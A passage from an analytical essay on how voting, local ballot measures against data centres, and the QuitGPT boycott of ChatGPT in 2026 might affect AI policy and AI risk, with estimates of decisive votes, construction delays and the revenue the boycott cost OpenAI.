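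Many Republicans seem to have opposed data centres without letting that decide their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, yet they overwhelmingly voted for Republicans. Lundry puts the share opposed at 62%. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reports that 93% of Republicans voted for their party's House candidates. Even if all of the other 7% opposed data centres, about nine in ten of the Republicans who opposed them stayed with their party. This comparison is rough because it mixes two polls, but the pattern resembles that of the nuclear freeze in 1984.

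Voters can broadly agree about AI without making it a priority. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, his respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that voters favoured the progressive position on AI by a double-digit margin. Most of them had something more urgent to vote about, or saw little difference between the candidates on AI.

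### What one vote can do

Someone who does put AI first may still wonder whether her vote is worth anything. A single vote changes the outcome only if the race is otherwise tied or a vote away from a tie, and the chance of a tie is roughly:

chance of a tie = probability density at an even split ÷ number of votes cast

The probability density is the height of the forecast curve at 50%, and shows how likely results close to 50% are. For example, a House race might have two candidates, 300,000 votes and a forecast of an exact tie. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the result should fall within 3 points of it about two-thirds of the time. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the density at 50% is 0.4 ÷ 0.03, or about 13.3. Dividing by 300,000 gives a chance of about 1 in 22,500.

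If the forecast gives one candidate 56% of the vote, an even split is two standard deviations away. The density there is only about 1.8, and the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 170,000. At 62%, the chance is about 1 in 67 million. That last figure is unreliable, because real forecasts go badly wrong more often than a bell curve implies.

Many American states settle a tied race by drawing lots, so a vote that breaks a tie raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 100% and is worth half as much as the victory itself. Suppose electing the better candidate is worth 10 cents to each of 340 million Americans, or $34 million in total. Then a vote for that candidate is worth about $750 to the country in the tied race, $100 in the 56% race and 25 cents in the 62% race. In all three, it is worth almost nothing to the voter personally. A vote for the worse candidate does equal damage, so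 knowing the candidates' positions matters most in close races.

Voters who switch candidates have twice the effect of people who would otherwise have stayed home, because they take a vote from one candidate and give it to the other. If 1% of the 300,000 voters put AI first, as in Buchanan's poll, that is 3,000 people. If a third of them switched to the same candidate because of AI, they would raise that candidate's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points in the tied race, but by only about 0.6 points if the candidate was expected to get 44% of the vote. A small group can matter in a close election if its members agree on whom to support and would not have voted that way anyway.

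In a safe seat, people usually have a better chance of affecting the outcome in the primary than in the general election. Fewer people vote in the primary, party loyalty doesn't settle the result, and forecasts are less certain. In a hypothetical primary with 80,000 votes, two evenly matched candidates and a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10,000, more than twice the chance in the close House race. Manhattan is safely Democratic, so the primary between Lasher and Bores was the contest that mattered there.

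A donor can also help candidates in other districts. If a campaign wins one more vote for every $500 it spends, a $50 gift wins a tenth of a vote. In the tied House race, a tenth of a vote is worth about 300 times as much as a whole vote in the seat where one candidate expects 62%. The $500 figure is an assumption, and the true cost is probably much higher where super PACs have already bought a lot of advertising. Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he still beat Husted in Ohio by about five points. A small gift probably does more for a little-known candidate in a primary or a state legislature race, who may not be able to afford leaflets.

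Only US citizens and permanent residents may give money to American candidates, so most of the world can't use this advice. The arithmetic of a tie applies to any election with one winner per district, as in Britain or India. Under proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, safe seats matter much less, because a vote anywhere in a large region can give a party one more seat.

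### Telling the candidates apart

A voter with an accurate high-level understanding of AI risk also needs to know which candidate would do more to reduce it. A Newsweek scorecard rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on their votes and public statements. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

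Party labels were therefore a fair guide for voters who wanted fewer data centres, but a poor one for voters worried about frontier AI, who would have had to look up individual members. The scorecard helps with that, but it covers only current members of Congress, so it can't compare an incumbent with a challenger from outside Congress. Its overall score can also mislead, because a member might want strict testing of frontier models and also want data centres in her state for the tax revenue and construction jobs.

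Campaign advertising was less informative. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs seldom mentioned their own industries in the Illinois primaries, and instead promised resistance to Trump and support for liberal policies. Few viewers could have guessed from the names on the advertisements that American Mission wanted light regulation of AI, or that Defending Our Values wanted more.

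Politicians and lobbyists can also describe very different policies in the same words. After Bores lost, a founder of Leading the Future said the group would keep backing supporters of a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", which most advocates of strict regulation would also say they want. A voter would learn more by asking candidates whether they support mandatory testing before release, whether a regulator should be able to block a dangerous model, and whether federal law should override stricter state laws.

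Even perfectly informed voters can't vote on AI separately from other issues. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the winner, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. A Democrat who followed Public First's advice would have had to vote against her party's position on health care, immigration and the war with Iran. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might accept that, but a voter who puts the chance at 1% and doubts that one House member can change it much has good reason not to.

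Primaries reduce this problem because the candidates agree on most other issues. But if they also agree on AI, as Bores and Lasher largely did, even a decisive vote does little for AI safety. A primary is more useful when the candidates differ on AI. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies more transparent. He made his defiance part of his campaign for the state senate and won.

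### Whether it was an AI election

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that anger about data centres hurt the Republicans because Trump was almost the only national politician still praising the centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by four University of Massachusetts survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, also suggests that the Republicans may have lost votes because of their ties to an unpopular industry. Some results fit this view. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and in South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey.

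Newsweek added that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. But it doesn't say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. If 13 in every 15 Republicans in similar districts were boosters, then boosters were no more likely than others to lose.

Much of the other evidence points to prices. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) polled 3,000 midterm voters and found that the cost of living was their strongest motive, though health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered. Voters in Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) blamed the Republican defeat mainly on the cost of living, petrol prices and the war. Reason itself reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats gained little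 by attacking data centres because Republican candidates had turned against them too. It may also be that Democrats in difficult districts, who would have done worse anyway, were more willing to try the issue.

These accounts overlap, since many voters opposed data centres because they feared higher electricity bills. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the one cause of rising costs that people could see and vote against. That seems the best reading of the polls. AI as an issue may have decided a few close races, but Democrats won so widely that they would almost certainly have taken the House without it.

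Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the election may determine AI policy, even though AI did not decide the result. Democrats have called AI a priority, their large majorities reduce their need to compromise, and members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. Hashim therefore expects stronger legislation on frontier AI, though it would still need Trump's signature. If he is right, people who voted because of grocery prices will have unintentionally changed AI policy.

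If Democrats and Republicans hold similar average views on safety and regulation, as Newsweek's scorecard suggests, replacing one with the other should change policy on data centres more than policy on frontier models. But averages don't show which members set the agenda or would defy the president, and both affect whether a bill passes.

Politicians may also respond to what they believe about voters, even if they are wrong. Mills reports that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. The Texas governor lost, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies are building many of them. These governors can slow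 construction in their states but have much less control over what companies do with the models they train elsewhere.

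## Local votes and objections: data centres

A governor can slow data centre construction across a state, and a few hundred residents can sometimes slow it in their own town. An AI company doesn't need a town's permission to start training a model, but residents may have a say in where the training happens. To build a data centre, the company needs land that local authorities have zoned for industry, a connection to the power grid, permits for any generators on the site, and often water for cooling. Officials usually publish the plans and hold hearings before they approve these things, and in many American towns residents can collect signatures and force a vote.

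It can take very few people. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents handed in 425 signatures to force a referendum on the city's plan to issue up to $50 billion in bonds for a data centre, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). The vote, set for 1 December, was about the financing and not directly about whether to allow the building. In bigger places it takes more. Seattle's council voted unanimously in June to freeze large new data centres after receiving more than 98,000 emails, as Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* notes. (Iceotope sells cooling equipment for data centres.)

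### A dispute in Harwood, North Dakota

In September 2025 the council of Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry so that a Texan company, Applied Digital, could build a multibillion-dollar data centre. In *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, Greenwood (2026) reports that residents worried about noise, water, air quality, traffic, electricity bills and the loss of the town's character, all of which concern having the building nearby rather than AI.

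Some residents then proposed a change to the town's charter. Before the council could approve another large project, it would have to get an independent technical review, publish more information, hold at least one public hearing, and explain its decision in writing with substantial evidence. The mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the change and disputed that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres.

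On 3 November 2026 the proposal lost by 325 votes to 105. The 430 votes equalled about 46% of the town's population, including children, so low turnout doesn't explain the result. Residents who had pushed for the proposal blamed a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

The new rules would have come too late to affect Applied Digital's project, so someone could have hated the data centre and still seen little point in them. Fortune's *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026) and several other news reports oversimplified when they called this a vote in favour of data centres. The decision that mattered most was the rezoning, 14 months earlier. Opponents in Mandan, also in North Dakota, have moved sooner. Their city votes on 15 December on a ban on data centres that use 25 megawatts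 or more, and the data centre that prompted the proposal still needs the city's approval.

### What voters decided in November

On 3 November the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests across ten states, with Harwood the exception. The table uses the count from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections.

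| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large centres | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Voters must approve certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
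| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Permission to use particular land | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Advisory vote in favour of data centres | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Nine of the 40 victories were advisory, and the other 31 had legal force. Four of those 31 came from Wilmington, Ohio, where residents voted separately on four pieces of land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned data centres or halted every planned one. That is an overstatement, because an advisory vote, a six-month moratorium or a demand for financial guarantees does neither.

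Other counts differ because they cover different periods or measures. McCauley reaches 47 by adding six votes from earlier in the year, all of which opponents also won. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a count of 45 from Fortune, and Mahoney's "nearly 40" links to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centres. The Harwood proposal covered large industrial projects in general, so trackers could reasonably differ on whether to include it. Classifications vary too. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio where Bonatesta lists three, probably because Bonatesta treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

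Opponents' 40 wins in 41 contests may overstate how widely American towns oppose data centres, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and people are most likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. But the opposition extends beyond these towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. The movement also grew quickly. Earlier in 2026, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed only five such votes for the whole year.

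### How much construction has stopped

Residents can also delay a project without a vote. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe an example in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction to investors and technology companies.

Oracle and the developer STACK planned a huge data-centre campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with its own gas-fired power. The applicant divided the power supply into two plants and requested an emissions limit for each just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules begin. State officials found that one of the plants could emit up to 521 tons. In March 2026 they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plans to amend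 its application. The state also refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review of the route.

Oracle gave up the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons a year but still need the pipeline. It told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029. The comments were only one of several causes, since the emissions and the pipeline route would have been a problem without them. If the fuel cells go ahead, nearby residents will have cleaner air, but the campus will still train and run the same kinds of models.

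Such delays to well-funded projects are rare, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Opponents much more often defeat projects for which nobody has ordered equipment or secured a power connection. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had recorded nine cancelled projects, and that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late. Some of these delays had causes other than local opposition, such as slow deliveries or a lack of power.

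By October, American localities had adopted more than 300 moratoria on data centres, covering areas with about 21 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, measured by the electricity the data centres can use. One GW is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Tom's Hardware article *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that SemiAnalysis checked the projects one by one and expected delays to only three, totalling 2.3 GW. In most cases the moratorium didn't cover the site, didn't affect a permit the project still needed, or would end before the developer needed the permit. SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending its forecasts of rapid growth, but checking individual permits is a better method than counting moratoria.

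### Goldman Sachs's warning

Statewide pauses could have a much larger effect. Goldman Sachs has warned that moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity, and two other calculations give similar figures. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41% of the national total. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) calculated before the election that candidates who wanted a pause were running in states with about 30 of the 62.2 GW due in 2028, or 48%.

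So the bank's figure is a fair estimate of how much planned capacity is in states that might pause construction, but a much weaker guide to how much will be late. The new governors have promised to pause construction until new rules are in place, not to ban it, and Thomas considers the 56.7 GW already under construction less exposed. Many of the other projects were never likely to go ahead. By April, companies had asked to connect more than 410 GW of large new users, mostly data centres, to the Texas grid, and Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of data centre demand there as phantom.

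Local moratoria delayed about 11% of the capacity in the areas they covered (2.3 of 21 GW). At the same rate, state pauses would delay between 4% and 5% of planned capacity. They will probably delay more, because a developer can't avoid a state's pause by moving to the next town, and because states issue permits that almost every large project needs.

Texas has more than half of the capacity that Thomas considers exposed. Governor Greg Abbott had already stopped new grid approvals in August and state environmental permits in September. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes laws to protect residents, but Republicans still control the state senate. Barkin and colleagues estimate that the permit freeze would last about eight months if it ended with the legislative session in May 2027, and nearly a year if it continued until new rules took effect.

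### Why residents object

The best evidence on motives is TrueDot's October poll, in which more people named higher bills as their main worry about data centres than named harm from AI. Trapnell also cites water use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the land the buildings take up. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors.

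Some worry about AI may not show up in formal objections. A planning board can refuse a building because of noise or traffic, but it usually has no power to refuse one because of what its computers will do. A resident who fears AI therefore has good reason to talk about the noise. In the pollster Brent Buchanan's focus groups, which Mills describes, people called data centres "soulless" and some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. When told that data centres also support satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough without new data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same panel that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, though he also thought their practical objections were reasonable. He saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that had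 voted for restrictions.

TrueDot's respondents who chose harm from AI may have been thinking of a lost job or a child attached to a chatbot rather than extinction or loss of control. The share who oppose data centres because of existential risk is therefore probably well below the share who chose harm from AI.

### Whether slower construction makes AI safer

Opponents of a data centre could still reduce AI risk without intending to. Companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train frontier models, and more to run them. Extra computing power has been one of the main reasons models keep improving, so if companies have nowhere to run the chips, the next generation of models should arrive later. That would give researchers more time to work on safety methods and legislators more time to write rules. Many of the local bans apply only to large data centres, the kind frontier developers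 need most.

SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to open in 2027. If all of the 2.3 GW that local moratoria hold up had been due that year, opponents would have delayed construction by about three weeks. If the whole 30 GW in Barkin and colleagues' calculation missed 2028, the country would add about 32 GW that year instead of 62, and end it roughly six months behind schedule. A six-month delay could be valuable if a legislature used it to require safety tests, but would achieve little if everyone just waited for construction to resume.

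Even this probably overstates the delay to frontier AI, because companies choose how to use the computing power they have. For example, a company might expect to have 10 GW and plan to use 3 GW for training and 7 GW for customers. If opponents delay 1 GW, the company can serve customers with 6 GW and still train its next model on schedule. People would notice slower or more expensive chatbots, but the most dangerous systems would arrive as planned. Companies can only do this up to a point, because customers help pay for training and could switch to a rival if their service got too much worse.

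*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) suggests that the main constraint on computing power could shift from buildings to chips. If it does, a town that blocks a data centre won't reduce the amount of computing power in use, because the same scarce chips will go into another one.

Companies can also build elsewhere, but it is hard to find direct evidence of how often a refusal leads them to do so. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the largest companies are "routing around the constraints". Knuhtsen and colleagues' forecast of what those companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months of cancellations and moratoria. Relocation could explain why the forecast changed so little, but so could the cancelled projects never having been serious. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have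 to trace where the customers of each rejected project put their chips instead.

Four of the November votes were in Maine, where there was little to relocate: the state had less than 5 megawatts of planned data centres when its governor vetoed a statewide ban in April. The Ohio votes are more significant, because developers have announced 21.9 gigawatts of data centres there that they have not started to build. Opposition in one Ohio town may only move a project to the next town. A proposed statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts would prevent that, but the project could still go to another state. By Thomas's figures, 59% of planned capacity is in states whose governors have not backed a pause. Moving would still delay a project, because the developer has to find land and power again.

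Data centre projects can also move abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed on a small scale in 2022. Developers then built heavily just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, though cheaper land and power would have attracted some of them anyway. Korolov (2026) notes in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that moratoria were in force in many parts of the world by August 2026. Developers therefore have fewer easy alternatives than before. But for someone worried about AI risk, a move abroad could be worse than no move if the new host country is less interested in regulating frontier models or has less power over the companies that train them.

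The most basic objection is that a data centre that opens late will train models in the same way as one that opens on time. The November measures don't require companies to test their models, admit auditors or stop if a system behaves dangerously. Slower construction could reduce risk by giving other people time to impose such rules, but it can't replace them.

### What better-informed opponents might do

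An accurate understanding of AI risk would not weaken the case against a data centre that raises electricity bills or keeps its neighbours awake, and it might give those neighbours another reason to attend the hearing. But they would also learn that one site among hundreds hardly affects frontier AI, and that their council has no control over how companies build models. People who oppose data centres because they generally dislike AI might object less if they learned that most AI researchers think its benefits match or outweigh its risks, though the replies in Buchanan's focus groups suggest that facts alone would not change many of their minds.

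The larger effect would probably be to redirect some of the opposition towards state governments. Several states are about to write new rules for data centres, and companies want permits and tax breaks from those states. A legislature could offer a tax break only to companies that publish the results of safety tests or let independent auditors examine their models. A town planning board could seldom set such conditions.

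So far the new governors have made local and economic demands. Hinojosa wants a voice for Texas communities, protection for household bills and an end to tax incentives. Amy Acton, who will govern Ohio, wants developers to use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. If opponents added demands about the safety of the models, they would be using their leverage against the risks that worry specialists most. They might also lose some allies, because neighbours who agree about electricity bills may disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

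## Leaving a product: the campaign to quit ChatGPT

Few people live near a planned data centre, but hundreds of millions use a chatbot, and they can quit in minutes without waiting for a hearing or an election. In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to leave ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed a military contract within days of the campaign's largest surge in support. Yet more people use ChatGPT now than before the boycott, and OpenAI's revenue has more than doubled in a year.

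### From a donation to a Pentagon contract

The campaign began over party politics. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after public records showed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. The organisers said in an interview for *Raving Against the Machine* that their first Instagram post drew 20 million views. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop giving to Trump and the technology industry's super PACs. They also wanted the company to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

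A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic then brought in many more people. Anthropic had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes (Ekpotu, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*). Dario Amodei refused because he wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a term usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

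Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and on 28 February it published an account of the terms. OpenAI claimed to have the same two limits as Anthropic and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and many users thought OpenAI had taken a deal that Anthropic had rejected on principle.

That Saturday, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, by Lee (2026) of Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached the top of Apple's American App Store the same day, and on 2 March its American downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

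Claude had already been climbing the App Store rankings. It ranked 124th on 28 January and rose after Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. The rankings reflect new downloads, not the number of users, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times larger than Claude's.

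### What OpenAI conceded

On 2 March OpenAI announced new contract wording. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the changes but not yet formally signed them.

The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That left the Pentagon free to use OpenAI's models on location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. The new wording prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

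On paper this is a real improvement. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument about surveillance that is a by-product of something else, and outsiders can't watch what happens on a classified network. The additions also left the terms on autonomous weapons as they were. OpenAI's models may not direct such weapons independently where law or policy already requires human control, so the limit depends partly on rules that the government writes. (OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed.)

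The organisers credit public pressure for Altman's change of mind. OpenAI employees also questioned the deal publicly, The Decoder reported, so the pressure did not come only from customers. Lost revenue is very unlikely to have been the reason, because consumers usually pay monthly and most people who cancelled over the weekend had not yet cost OpenAI any money when it changed the contract on Monday. Altman was probably more worried about the company's reputation, its staff and what customers might do next.

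QuitGPT's other main demand, an end to the donations, had not been met when its organisers gave the interview. Meeting either demand would not make frontier models less likely to escape control or to help someone build a biological weapon. The campaign addressed misuse and the concentration of power, and people could support it without knowing anything about the other risks.

### What the campaign counted

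The campaign claimed 700,000 people before the Pentagon deal, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026). Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* puts the total at more than 1.5 million just after the deal, and FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) puts it at more than 2.5 million about a week after the dispute began. By June the campaign claimed four million on its website, and the organisers told their interviewers 4.5 million.

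None of these figures is a count of cancellations. The 1.5 million and 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, signed up, pledged to stop, or only shared a post about the boycott. According to a footnote on QuitGPT's website in February, the total covered anyone who had shared on social media or joined on the site. By March the organisers were also using app data, according to TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* (2026). That data could include people who had left ChatGPT without hearing of the campaign. Someone who signed up and shared a post may have been counted twice, and a running total of actions doesn't fall when people return to ChatGPT.

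Journalists often reported these actions as lost customers. The introduction to *Raving Against the Machine* credits QuitGPT with getting over four million people to cancel subscriptions, but in the interview the organisers estimate that they caused just over 200,000, which would be fewer than one in twenty of the people they count as members. They gave no evidence for the estimate, and their figure for the rise in uninstalls, almost 600%, is twice Sensor Tower's.

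The 295% is easy to misread too, because Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls. If 10,000 Americans removed the app on an ordinary day, 39,500 would have done so on 28 February, which is a large increase but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% that Saturday, but Lee puts daily use only 2% below the week before, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Some of the people who removed the app may also have switched to the website or kept paying, since removing the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

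The surge in uninstalls lasted longer than a weekend but then faded. Futurism reported that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Part of both increases must come from the app having more users than in 2025.

### How much money was at stake

If all 2.5 million people had cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost:

2.5 million × $20 × 12 months = $600 million a year

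The true loss was certainly much smaller, because most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) says that roughly 50 million of the 900 million weekly users at the time were paying subscribers. He imagines ten million people leaving, which he considers far more than the actual number, and assumes that 5% of them paid. The table compares these possibilities with OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of September.

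| Assumption | Paying customers lost | Revenue lost per year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the campaign counted in March was paying and cancelled | 2.5 million | $600 million | 1.2% |
| Alberto's scenario | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.24% |
| The organisers' own estimate | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.1% |

OpenAI's growth has been large enough to hide any of these losses. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. At that pace, OpenAI was adding about $140 million of annualized revenue every day, enough to make up for 200,000 cancellations in about eight hours and 2.5 million in a little over four days.

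ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 900 million to 1.2 billion by September, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the boycott, so these figures don't rule out an effect. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) described missed sales targets and a continuing problem with subscribers leaving. But it linked the sales shortfall to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, and OpenAI had missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before the boycott began.

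The organisers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so no market price could have fallen. The organisers may have multiplied the lost subscription revenue by the ratio of the company's estimated value to its revenue. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The claimed $1.5 billion loss is about 0.1% of that.

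### Why the boycott is hard to see in the data

The best evidence on how customers behave comes from card payments. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) tracked 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026 and identified their payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, only 2.9% of these consumers paid for any of the four companies' AI services, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic.

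If the 2.4% applies to all of the roughly 270 million American adults, OpenAI had about 6.5 million paying consumers in the United States. A loss of 2.5 million would have been enormous, even spread over several countries, and hard to miss in the app data.

Customers also leave routinely. At the four companies, only 20% to 45% of paying customers were still paying a year later. If OpenAI matched the best of the four and kept 45%, it would still lose about 3.6 million of its 6.5 million American subscribers in an ordinary year, or 300,000 a month, and replace them with others. QuitGPT claims 200,000 cancellations worldwide over several months, which is less than one month of these normal American losses.

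Egan and colleagues found that people switch more around major model releases, and that customers are sensitive to price and care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it. The economist Jason Furman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), argues that easy switching has forced companies to pass improvements on to users. He points out that the standard price has stayed at $20 for three years while the products have become much better.

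Joining the boycott is easy, because someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Google's Gemini pays about the same and gets a similar product. The gap between belief and action should therefore be narrower than for private acts on climate change, such as giving up flights. But because leaving is so easy, it reveals little about a person's motives. A customer who cancelled in March may have been angry about surveillance, annoyed by advertisements, or curious about a rival's new features. Anthropic, for example, had just made it easier to move saved information from other chatbots to Claude. OpenAI can't easily tell these customers apart, and it can win many of them back with a better model or a lower price without changing any policy.

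ChatGPT was already losing market share before the campaign existed. According to Alberto, its share of the American mobile market fell from 69% in January 2025 to 45% a year later, while Gemini and xAI's Grok gained. The campaign may have caused some of the later losses, but it doesn't explain the trend, especially since it advises people not to use Grok.

If the boycott mattered, the politics of the dispute suggest that cancellations in the first week of March should have risen more in strongly Democratic areas than in Republican ones. That gap should also be larger than in the weeks after an ordinary model release. Researchers could get closer to an answer by checking this with card data that record where customers live.

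### Giving up chatbots altogether

QuitGPT never asked people to stop using AI, and its organisers told interviewers that they are not an anti-AI movement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) went further in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that the public should boycott all generative AI because no company has a serious plan for managing its dangers. He wrote the essay in September, after Evan Hubinger warned that AI could kill everyone.

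This demand follows more directly from a belief in existential risk, but meeting it means giving up far more. In March 2026, Stanford researchers ran online choice experiments to estimate how much Americans would need to be paid to go without chatbots for a month. Brynjolfsson's *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports an average of $124.50 and a median of $11.40. Eight months earlier, the average was $98 and the median $3.40.

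Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month in return for $11.40 or less. The average amount users would want is eleven times higher because a minority value chatbots very highly. People who use chatbots often, use them at work or pay for them want the most compensation, so a total boycott would be easiest for the people who matter least to the companies' revenue. It is also getting harder, as the amount the typical user would want more than tripled in eight months.

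### When boycotts work

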